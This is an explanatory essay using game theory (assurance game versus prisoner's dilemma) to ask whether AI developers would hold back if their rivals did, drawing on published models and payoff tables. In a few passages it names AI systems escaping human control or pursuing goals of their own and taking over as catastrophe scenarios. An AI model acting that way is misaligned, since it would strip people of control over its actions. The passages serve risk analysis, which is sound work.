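# Is restraint among AI developers a stag hunt? The assurance-game argument and its evidence

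## The stag hunt, the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

In a stag hunt, every party does best if all of them cooperate, but a party whose partners don't cooperate is better off not cooperating either. Game theorists also call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma, because only doubt about one another keeps the parties from the best outcome.

Some writers apply this idea to AI developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems. They argue that developers who fear a catastrophe would rather all hold back than all race. A catastrophe here means a disaster from AI that also ruins the developer who caused it, such as a lasting loss of human control. Holding back, or restraint, means developing more slowly or stopping so that safety work can keep up, while racing means developing as fast as possible even though that work suffers. On this view, developers race only because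 each doubts that the others would show restraint, and credible reassurance might be enough to end the race. A rival view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would race even if it knew its competitors were holding back. Much of what developers say and do fits either view, so the two games need to be distinguished precisely.

### From a hunting party to a game

The stag hunt story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who used it in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) to illustrate how crudely early humans dealt with each other. Men hunting a deer understood that each had to keep his position, but if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he chased it and worried little about what his companions lost. He left because he did not look ahead, not because he feared that another hunter would leave first. That fear was added later, and the modern game depends on it.

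The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to the story. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever his partner does. Two who go for the stag get 4 each, but one who goes for it alone gets nothing. If a hunter has no idea what his partner will do and treats both choices as equally likely, the stag is worth 2 to him on average and the hare 3. He therefore chooses the hare, even though he would get more if both hunted the stag. Game theorists call hare hunting "risk-dominant" in such a case. Rational hunters can still choose the stag, but they need some trust to do so. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

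The name "assurance" goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), which examined how much a society should save and invest for the future. Sen described two games that people might be playing when they decide whether to contribute, and Hammond (2008) compares them in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the rest do. The "assurance problem" differs only when everybody else contributes, in which case each person does better by contributing too.

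In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the stag hunt to the arming of states. His states most prefer general disarmament, followed by staying heavily armed while others disarm, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed among armed neighbours. A state with these preferences may still fear another that shares them, even though the other would give up its own first choice by arming. Jervis explains that a hunter's partner might misunderstand the situation, lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect that a third member of the party is unreliable. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the speaker to leave. States have further grounds for worry. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, and many of the steps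 a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of the title.

In a footnote, Jervis quotes part of a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who leaves mutual restraint out of the possible outcomes will conclude that racing is the better choice.

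### The assurance game in numbers

Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A payoff is a number for how much a developer values an outcome, all things considered, and higher is better. There are four of them, and the letters are the standard ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) glosses as reward, temptation, punishment and sucker:

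- R is a developer's payoff when both restrain.
- T is its payoff when it races and the other restrains.
- P is its payoff when both race.
- S is its payoff when it restrains and the other races.

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is a best reply to anything the other player might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

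In an assurance game, R is greater than both T and P, and P is greater than S. The example here uses R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the same order of preference that Jervis gives his states. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top-left cell, A and B both restrain and each gets 4. If either switched to racing while the other kept restraining, the one that switched would get only 3. Neither gains by switching alone, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium.

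In the top right cell, A restrains and B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 3. Given the other's choice, each would have done better by switching, since A would have got 2 by racing and B would have got 4 by restraining. The outcome then depends on who switches first. If B does, they reach mutual restraint, and if A does, they reach mutual racing. The bottom left cell is the same situation with the players' roles reversed.

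In the bottom-right cell, both developers race and each gets 2. A developer that stopped racing alone would get 0, so mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, although both developers prefer the one at the top left. Neither choice is dominant, because each developer's best reply is to match what the other does. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

### One number changed

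If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing against a restrained competitor gives a developer its highest payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint (top left) still pays 4 each, but it is no longer an equilibrium because either developer can now get 5 by switching to racing alone. At the top right, A restrains and gets 0 while B races and gets 5. B has no reason to switch, but A would get 2 by racing, and its switch would lead to mutual racing. The same is true at the bottom left with the roles reversed. Mutual racing (bottom right) pays 2 each, and it is the only equilibrium because a developer that stopped alone would again fall to 0.

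Racing is dominant here because it gives A 5 rather than 4 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. Any game with this order of payoffs, T > R > P > S, is a prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that racing is its best choice. It can ignore the other player's intentions, which a player in an assurance game must consider.

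A small change in circumstances can turn one game into another, even with the same players. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, returns to the rowing boat to show this. If the two men sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone turns the boat in circles, so the game is a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, either can bring the boat home alone. When a hot dinner waits across the lake, each will row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. Without the dinner, each would rather sit back while the other rows, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Which game AI developers face similarly depends on what they would get from racing alone, and that depends in large part on how likely they think it is to end in catastrophe.

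### What the two games have in common

In both tables, a developer prefers mutual restraint (4) to mutual racing (2), and mutual racing to being the only one to restrain (0). The games differ only in whether T, the payoff from racing while the competitor restrains, exceeds R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If it does, a developer would race even against a competitor it *knew* to be restraining. The temptation, T minus R, is minus 1 in the assurance game and plus 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

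Some of the obvious evidence is therefore consistent with both games. A developer that sincerely says it would stop if everyone stopped prefers R to P, but so do players in both games. A developer that races while its competitors race is also making its best reply in both. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure the others would show restraint. No developer is in that position when everybody is racing, so its choice there has to be inferred from other evidence.

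The two developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game. A races whatever B does. B would match restraint with restraint, but if it knows A's payoffs, it knows that A will race, so its best reply is to race too. Both end up with 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts this case as a dilemma, but one in which B has to know A's ranking as well as its own. Reassurance can therefore work only if both developers prefer R to T.

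Adding players makes agreement harder. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can easily know the other's mind, but that a thousand people cannot. In the assurance problem as Hammond describes it, contributing is the best reply only when every other player contributes, so a single hold-out removes the others' reason to contribute. Some groups are less fragile, since a hunt may succeed with one man missing. Whether restraint among developers could survive one hold-out is an empirical question that the two-player tables do not settle.

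### What reassurance can do in each game

Suppose both developers are racing and A receives conclusive proof that B is about to restrain. In the assurance game, A would then get 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it restrains. If B gets the same proof about A, B restrains too, and each developer's payoff rises from 2 to 4 without any penalty or change in what either wants. Neither then has a reason to resume racing while it trusts the other to keep restraining.

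If A has the same proof that B will hold back in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 by holding back too and 5 by racing. A therefore races, and B gets 0. Better information about B doesn't change the outcome, because A wasn't racing out of doubt about B. Jervis writes that when the game is played only once, "the only rational response is to defect".

Visibly acting first also helps in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, if A starts restraining, B sees it and follows because it prefers a payoff of 4 to 3. A can predict this, so leading carries little risk. In the dilemma, B would respond to A's restraint by racing, so A expects this and never starts. In practice, A may not know which of the two games B is playing, which makes leading risky.

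A prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for a change in the payoffs. If an authority imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any developer that races in the second table, T falls from 5 to 3.5 and P from 2 to 0.5, while R and S stay at 4 and 0. The result is an assurance game, in which reassurance can help. With a penalty of 2.5, T is 2.5 and P is minus 0.5, so restraint is the dominant strategy and neither developer needs reassurance. Jervis's list of factors that favour cooperation covers both kinds of remedy. Some change the payoffs by making mutual cooperation more rewarding, exploitation less profitable, mutual defection worse or being exploited less painful. The remaining factor raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, and only this is reassurance in the strict sense.

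Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can deter defection, as a penalty would. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another, and that players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. With the payoffs of the second table, two developers following the conditional rule can expect 10 each over the whole series. One that always races against such a partner gets 5 in the opening round and 2 in each round after that, for an expected total of about 8, and leaves its partner with 3. Two that always race get 5 each. Each developer therefore does better by matching the other's strategy, so the series is an assurance game even though every round is a prisoner's dilemma. The problem of trust remains, as Skyrms stresses, since the conditional rule is the better choice only if the other player follows it too. The threat behind the rule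 also requires a next round. If a developer that raced alone could win outright, or cause a catastrophe, before the others could respond, the game would be much closer to a single play.

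## The argument that AI developers face an assurance game

The argument that AI developers are playing an assurance game has five steps:

1. Racing makes a catastrophe substantially more likely.
2. A catastrophe would ruin the winner of the race as well as the losers.
3. A developer would therefore hold back if it knew that its rivals were holding back.
4. It would still race if its rivals were racing.
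5. Developers that race therefore do so only because they fear that others will not hold back.

The first two steps are claims about AI, while the third amounts to R > T and the fourth to P > S.

The third step does not follow from the first two alone. A developer might accept some chance of ruin for a large enough prize, so it would match a rival's restraint only if the danger outweighed what it could win by racing. The conclusion in the fifth step covers only developers that take the danger seriously, because a developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if it doesn't fear its rivals.

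### Where the argument comes from

Some people who worried about a race to dangerous AI saw it as a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online discussion, includes a passage from the book *Singularity Rising* in which rival nations know that haste could produce a world-destroying machine. They badly want an agreement but cannot reach one because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the passage, each might keep building even after the other had stopped, because the first nation to control such a machine would control everything.

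Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has long doubted that the prize is worth having on those terms. Grace (2026) writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". She concedes that the point is hard to get across, because the people involved say they are racing and act accordingly.

The most developed version of the argument is in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Katzke and Futerman were responding to a November 2024 recommendation from a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The commission had called for a state programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable humans at all intellectual work. Katzke and Futerman wrote instead about artificial superintelligence, which would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all such work.

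### The case against a Manhattan Project for AI

Their paper grants the assumptions behind the case for racing and derives from them a reason not to race. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. The leap would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a weaker state could still threaten retaliation. A state racing for such a technology would face three dangers and would have to survive all of them to win.

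The first is war, because a nuclear power that expected to end up at its rival's mercy would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories while there was still time. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing against it. It could try to work in secret, but a project that large would be unlikely to stay hidden. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. Good security would stop rivals from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

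The second danger is loss of control. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. Existing methods of control might not work on a much stronger system, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop new ones. Competition makes this worse by drawing resources away from safety.

Finally, a state that keeps control of its superintelligence might still lose its political system. The few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign powers, which would make a coup much easier. If the United States raced to protect liberal democracy, winning could therefore lead to a coup that ended it.

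The critique succeeds against people who hold both assumptions, but not against someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy. It also overstates its case on loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue only that a decisive military advantage would make loss of control *more* likely and take no position on how likely it is, yet they summarise the result as a high probability. Whether the danger of racing would stop a state from racing alone depends on how high that probability actually is.

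### From danger to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, which the United States considers equally bad. Going ahead therefore halves the risk of the worst outcome, so a state that cares above all about survival goes ahead, even though doing so may destroy humanity.

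With the same numbers, holding back would be the safer choice for the United States if it came to believe that the chance of China going ahead was only 5 percent. It was racing out of fear, as the fifth step claims, so reassuring information about China would stop it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, if their table lists the column player's payoff first, which is the only order that matches their text. They add that the further apart the two equilibria are, the less a state needs to trust its rival, so restraint could be possible even with checks on compliance that are "far from perfect".

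This is right with their payoffs. If *q* is the probability that the other side shows restraint, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one ninth. This is the trust threshold, the lowest value of *q* at which restraint is worth choosing. A state would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. In the earlier assurance game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is two thirds.

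Their own example about China is far more demanding. The United States holds back only if it puts the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent, so the threshold for its confidence in China's restraint is 90 percent. Checks far from perfect might well not provide that much confidence. Both sets of numbers describe an assurance game, but restraint is easy to reach with the first set and fragile with the second.

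The example also counts only the chance of the worst outcome, so it leaves out any benefit from winning. That suits a state concerned only with survival, for which any real risk of losing control is a reason not to build superintelligence if nobody else will. A player that also wanted the benefits of superintelligence might accept a 10 percent risk even if it were certain its rival had stopped, in which case its game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

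### A different route to the same game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also begin with the case for racing, but reach the assurance game by changing the payoffs one at a time. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
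| A race brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the others | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The second row adds catastrophic risk, which makes mutual racing worse but doesn't change the type of game, because each side would still race against a restrained rival. The other two adjustments do change it. One is doubt that the leader would dominate, because a small lead may not be enough and rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its work. The other is the value of working together, for instance on safety techniques and on preventing misuse.

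Oddly, the argument has the risks lower P but not T. If a catastrophe would ruin the winner, it should also lower T, the payoff of a developer that races alone, and correcting this would strengthen the conclusion. The uncorrected argument does have the advantage of not needing a high probability of catastrophe, because it also relies on doubt about the prize. But raising R from 3 to 5 assumes that the parties actually cooperate, not just that each holds back.

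Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do more than Katzke and Futerman to support the claim that racing raises the risk. They list five kinds of catastrophe:

- AI systems with goals of their own take over.
- Somebody uses an obedient system to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions leads to a general collapse.
- People hand over control to machines little by little under competitive pressure.

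Success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, would remove only the first. The others require laws, agreements and institutional changes, many of which can't be rushed. Racing also shortens the time available for technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them.

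They acknowledge the serious objection that safety researchers may need powerful systems, both to study and to help with the research, in which case slowing AI down slows safety work too. This weakens the argument about lost research time but has little effect on the argument about laws and institutions, which would still need the time.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple two-player model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A player that builds it alone either succeeds in aligning it and gets the winner's payoff, or fails and brings ruin on everyone. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome. When ruin is unlikely, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once ruin is likely enough that building alone is worse than nobody building,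 the game becomes a stag hunt.

How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect where that change occurs. The case for racing often rests on how terrible it would be if the other side won. In the model, that fear is a reason to race only against a rival who is already racing, because a player whose rival has stopped cannot come second.

### Is there any point in joining a ruinous race?

The fourth step looks hard to reconcile with the first two. If racing leads to ruin, a developer that sees its rival racing would seem to gain nothing by joining in. It might do better to stay out and hope the rival gets lucky. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no assurance game, and fear could not explain why anyone races.

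The usual reply is that by this point the rival has already created most of the danger. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning, a second racer adds only slightly to the risk but greatly reduces the chance that its opponent will dominate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more extreme version, in which the risk of catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Players therefore race no matter how large the risk is.

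Cancelling the danger out of the comparison between racing and stopping is reasonable when another developer will create it anyway, but not when all the others have stopped, because the one still racing is then the source of the danger and could remove it by stopping too. The model therefore supports the claim that developers race when others race, but it does not refute the claim that they would hold back if the others did.

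Whether joining a race makes sense depends on how much risk the second racer adds and how bad it is to lose. Suppose a developer values a catastrophe at 0, a safe victory by its rival at 4, restraint by both at 8 and its own safe victory at 10. The probability of catastrophe is 30 percent if one developer races and 40 percent if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

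- If both restrain, the developer gets 8.
- If it races alone, it can expect 70 percent of 10, which is 7.
- If both race, it can expect 60 percent of the average of 10 and 4, which is 4.2.
- If it restrains while the other races, it can expect 70 percent of 4, which is 2.8.

This is an assurance game. Joining the race is better than staying out, and would still be better unless the second racer raised the risk from 30 percent to 60 percent or more. The fourth step can therefore hold even when racing is very dangerous.

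Now suppose that the developer trusts its rival and values the rival's safe victory at 9. If the rival races, staying out is worth 6.3 to the developer and joining is worth only 5.7, so the developer would rather let the rival go ahead alone. The fourth step therefore holds only if rivals regard each other's success as a serious loss. This condition is met in Katzke and Futerman's example, where the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control.

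The reply works if the danger comes mainly from the first developer to race, but much of the case against racing is that competition leads each side to neglect safety. If competition is the main source of danger, a second racer adds a great deal of it, and joining looks less attractive. A developer whose rivals had stopped could also take more care, which would make going ahead alone more attractive. The assurance-game argument is therefore strongest if superintelligence is hard to control even for a developer that faces no competition.

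Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They consider the case unrealistic, partly because each side's racing encourages the other. They also observe that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, which would count against racing even against such an opponent. In 2025, they denied that states had begun a race to AGI. Companies were already competing, however, so they ordinarily face the choice of whether to keep racing against rivals that are also racing.

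### From states to companies

Most of this literature is about governments. Babic and Wong (2026) compare the rivalry between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which part of the stag is avoiding dangerous mistakes about each other's intentions. On the other side of the debate, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats the United States and China as the players, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon call the race a prisoner's dilemma in their title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. In the LessWrong post, the feared rival can be another company or China, and the model treats both in the same way.

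Katzke and Futerman's three dangers do not all apply equally well to companies. Loss of control does apply, because a system that escaped human control would ruin the company that built it along with everyone else. War applies less well, because if a foreign government attacked American data centres, two American companies would be exposed to much the same attack whichever of them was ahead. Concentrated power could actually appeal to the winner. Katzke and Futerman include "the one company" among those who might end up controlling a superintelligence, and that company could see such control as a prize even though it threatens the country's democracy. For companies, then, the claim that catastrophe ruins the winner depends almost entirely on loss of control.

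The claim that competition among companies is dangerous has more direct support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes the fierce competition to the enormous commercial value of the most capable systems, and warns that this competition raises the risk for everyone in the long run. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the amount spent on speed and raises the risk. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

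A firm in that position looks much like the frightened developer in the argument, since it races even though it expects to lose by doing so. But this does not mean that it would stop if its rivals did. In this model, the risk grows as competition moves resources out of safety, so without rivals the firm could spend more on safety and might then find it worthwhile to go on alone.

The assumption about motives is even harder to transfer from states to companies. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, and their argument for restraint depends on this. A company can profit from a better model long before anyone reaches superintelligence, and being slightly ahead may be enough to win customers. These gains raise T even without a military advantage, so a company could accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* about the danger of superintelligence and still want to race against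 a restrained competitor.

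## How likely catastrophe must be for restraint to be the best reply

A developer weighs the danger of racing against what it could win. As the danger grows, its preferences change at three points:

- Once R > P, it would rather that both developers restrained than that both raced.
- Once R > T, it restrains if it expects the other developer to restrain.
- Once S > P, it restrains even if it expects the other to race.

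If only R > P holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If R > T also holds, it is an assurance game. If S > P holds as well, restraint is the dominant strategy, so the developer needs no reassurance about what others will do.

### What speed is worth in RAND's model

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND calculate the point at which R exceeds T. In their model, two states each choose a pace of development once, without knowing the other's choice. The baseline pace corresponds to restraint and the accelerated pace to racing. A state that races puts less effort into reducing risk.

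Exactly one of the two will develop AGI. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the catastrophic risk that acceleration brings. The four payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
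- T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − *c*
- S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*

When both states race, neither improves its chance of winning and both bear the risk of catastrophe. The payoffs for mutual restraint (R) and mutual racing (P) therefore differ only by the cost *c*, so even a tiny risk makes both states prefer mutual restraint (R > P).

R > T is harder to reach. By racing alone, a state raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint only if

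*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what speed is worth to a lone racer. If *c* is smaller than this, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the game has the payoffs of an assurance game, though Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Racing alone raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so speed is worth 1.6.

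| Cost of acceleration | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Assurance game |

If *c* is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause, the threshold probability is 1.6 divided by that loss. This is 8 percent if the loss is 20, twice the value of winning, and 16 percent if the loss is only 10.

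These percentages depend heavily on how much speed helps. If the slower side would still win 45 percent of the time, speed is worth only 0.4, and with a loss of 20 the threshold is 2 percent. If the slower side would have no chance, speed is worth 4, and the same loss gives a threshold of 20 percent. Two developers could agree about the danger and still be in different games because one thinks a few months' lead decides the outcome.

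Anything that makes a lone racer less likely to win therefore lowers the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers international agreements that rely on AI chips able to prove how their owners use them. It assumes that the risk of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10 percent and that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping to the agreement. The agreement is then stable if a defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent, because 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is almost exactly 1, the value of keeping to the agreement.

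Raising *c* above 1.6 does not make restraint likely. In RAND's model, the trust threshold, which is how confident a state must be that the other will restrain before it does so itself, equals the value of speed divided by *c*. When *c* is just above 1.6, the state must be almost certain. When *c* is 3.2, it needs to be 50 percent confident, and when *c* is 16, only 10 percent.

### Profits along the way

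The one-shot model leaves out the money that a company makes from better models before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues add such returns in a longer version, in which the two states invest round after round until AGI arrives. If each state keeps to one pace throughout, the condition for R > T becomes

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + N*e*,

where *e* is how much more a lone racer earns in each round than it would under mutual restraint, and N is the number of rounds that the states expect to pass before AGI arrives.

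If racing alone earns an extra 0.5 per round in the earlier example, with nine rounds to go, the threshold for *c* rises from 1.6 to 6.1. For a catastrophe that costs 20, the probability needed rises from 8 percent to just over 30 percent. A commercial gain per round of one twentieth of the final prize therefore makes a fairly easy condition hard to meet. The effect reverses if customers prefer the more careful developer, because *e* is then negative.

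This effect is probably smaller in reality than in the model, because the model fixes the chance of AGI arriving in each round, whatever the states do. If racing brought AGI closer, a lone racer would have fewer rounds in which to collect its extra earnings.

### Slowing down and stopping have different thresholds

In RAND's model, someone always builds AGI. Restraint means building it more carefully, and a state that restrains still has an even chance of coming second. The worse it is to lose, the larger A − B is, and the more likely catastrophe must be for restraint to be the best reply.

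In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. That removes the payoff from losing, but also the benefits of the technology. A player whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too only if the probability of ruin is greater than

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of ruin).

If ruin is as bad as winning is good, the threshold for restraint is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If ruin is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent. According to the post, the last ratio is plausible because ruin means losing control of the future for good and probably extinction.

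Whether restraint means slowing down or stopping can matter more than any of the numbers. In the RAND example, a developer that won the prize of 10 and then lost 20 in a catastrophe would end up with minus 10, so ruin is as bad for it as winning is good. It would match a rival's slowdown if racing carried a risk of catastrophe above 8 percent. If the rival stopped for good and the alternative to racing was no AGI at all, worth 0, the developer would race unless the risk was above 50 percent. For a pause that ended once the technology was safe, the threshold would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how long the pause lasted and who was likely to win afterwards.

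### Added risk and total risk

All of these conditions depend on the risk that racing *adds*. Suppose two developers in the RAND example both put the loss from a catastrophe at 20. The first expects a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it races alone and 25 percent if everybody restrains. Racing adds 5 percentage points, so *c* is 1. That is less than 1.6, so this developer races against a restrained rival. The second expects a 10 percent chance if it races alone and none if everybody restrains. Its *c* is 2, which is more than 1.6, so it restrains if its rival does. The first developer is in a prisoner's dilemma even though it thinks catastrophe is much more likely.

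A developer can thus think catastrophe very likely and still have little selfish reason to slow down, if it also thinks that slowing down would not help much. Most published figures do not separate the two beliefs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares its thresholds with leaders' estimates, such as the 10 percent or more given by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. That comparison is fair for a complete stop, which would remove all risk from superintelligence while it lasted. For a slowdown, the comparison also requires knowing how much of the risk the leaders expected to remain.

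### How much danger a second racer adds

If S > P, a developer does better by holding back even when its rival is already racing. In RAND's model, however, P exceeds S by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). The cost of catastrophe, *c*, does not appear in this difference because one accelerating state is enough to impose the whole cost on both. A state that holds back therefore lowers its chance of winning without reducing its exposure to catastrophe, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how large *c* is.

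The harm from a catastrophe cancels out here, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That paper also considers a developer that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. Such a developer thinks that beating a racing rival reduces the risk, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to join the race.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, shows that the answer depends heavily on how much risk a second racer adds. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he models two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. A party that starts it gains 1, and each process does expected damage *r* to both parties. He works out two extreme cases. In one, the risks add up, so two processes do expected damage of 2*r*. In the other, self-improvement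 either always ends in disaster or never does, so two attempts are no more dangerous than one.

| Damage *r* | The risks add up | The risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race and are glad of it | Both race and are glad of it |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race and are glad of it |
| Above 1 | Restraint is dominant | Stag hunt |

If the risks add up, the game is not a stag hunt at any level of danger. A party that would harm itself by racing alone harms itself just as much by joining a race, so R > T and S > P become true at the same level of danger. If the risks do not add up, the game is a stag hunt for every *r* above 1. Conitzer compares this second case to two tenants of a duplex house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since more candles won't change whether the house burns.

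He suspects that the truth lies between the extremes, and his model extends easily to such cases. Suppose a second racer adds a fraction *k* of the damage done by the first. The game is then a stag hunt when *r* is between 1 and 1/*k*. That range is 1 to 2 if the second racer adds half as much damage as the first, and 1 to 10 if it adds a tenth as much.

The same change also gives RAND's model an upper limit. With *k* at one half, the earlier example is an assurance game when *c* is between 1.6 and 3.2. For a loss of 20, that means a risk of 8 to 16 percent from the first racer. Above that range, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating states created more risk than one.

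So the danger can be too great for an assurance game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms adjusting their speed continuously, has the same pattern. Only racing is stable at low risk, only pacing is stable at high risk, and either is stable in between.

### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models a race in which a restrained player can win and thereby prevent the catastrophe. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. The winner's system is safe if the winner paused, but there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. Both sides lose C if there is a catastrophe.

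Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the contest is. Roussel and colleagues write *s* for a racer's safety level, here 0.85, and σ for the uncertainty. Racing against a paused rival multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^B, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and B = (1 − *s*)/σ. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If the two states are equally capable, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent.

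At parity, mutual restraint beats mutual racing for every C, because it leaves the chances of winning unchanged and removes the risk. The other two conditions are:

- R > T when C > ½ · W(1 − *e*^−B)/(1 − *s*) − 1
- S > P when C > ½ · *s*W(*e*^B − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

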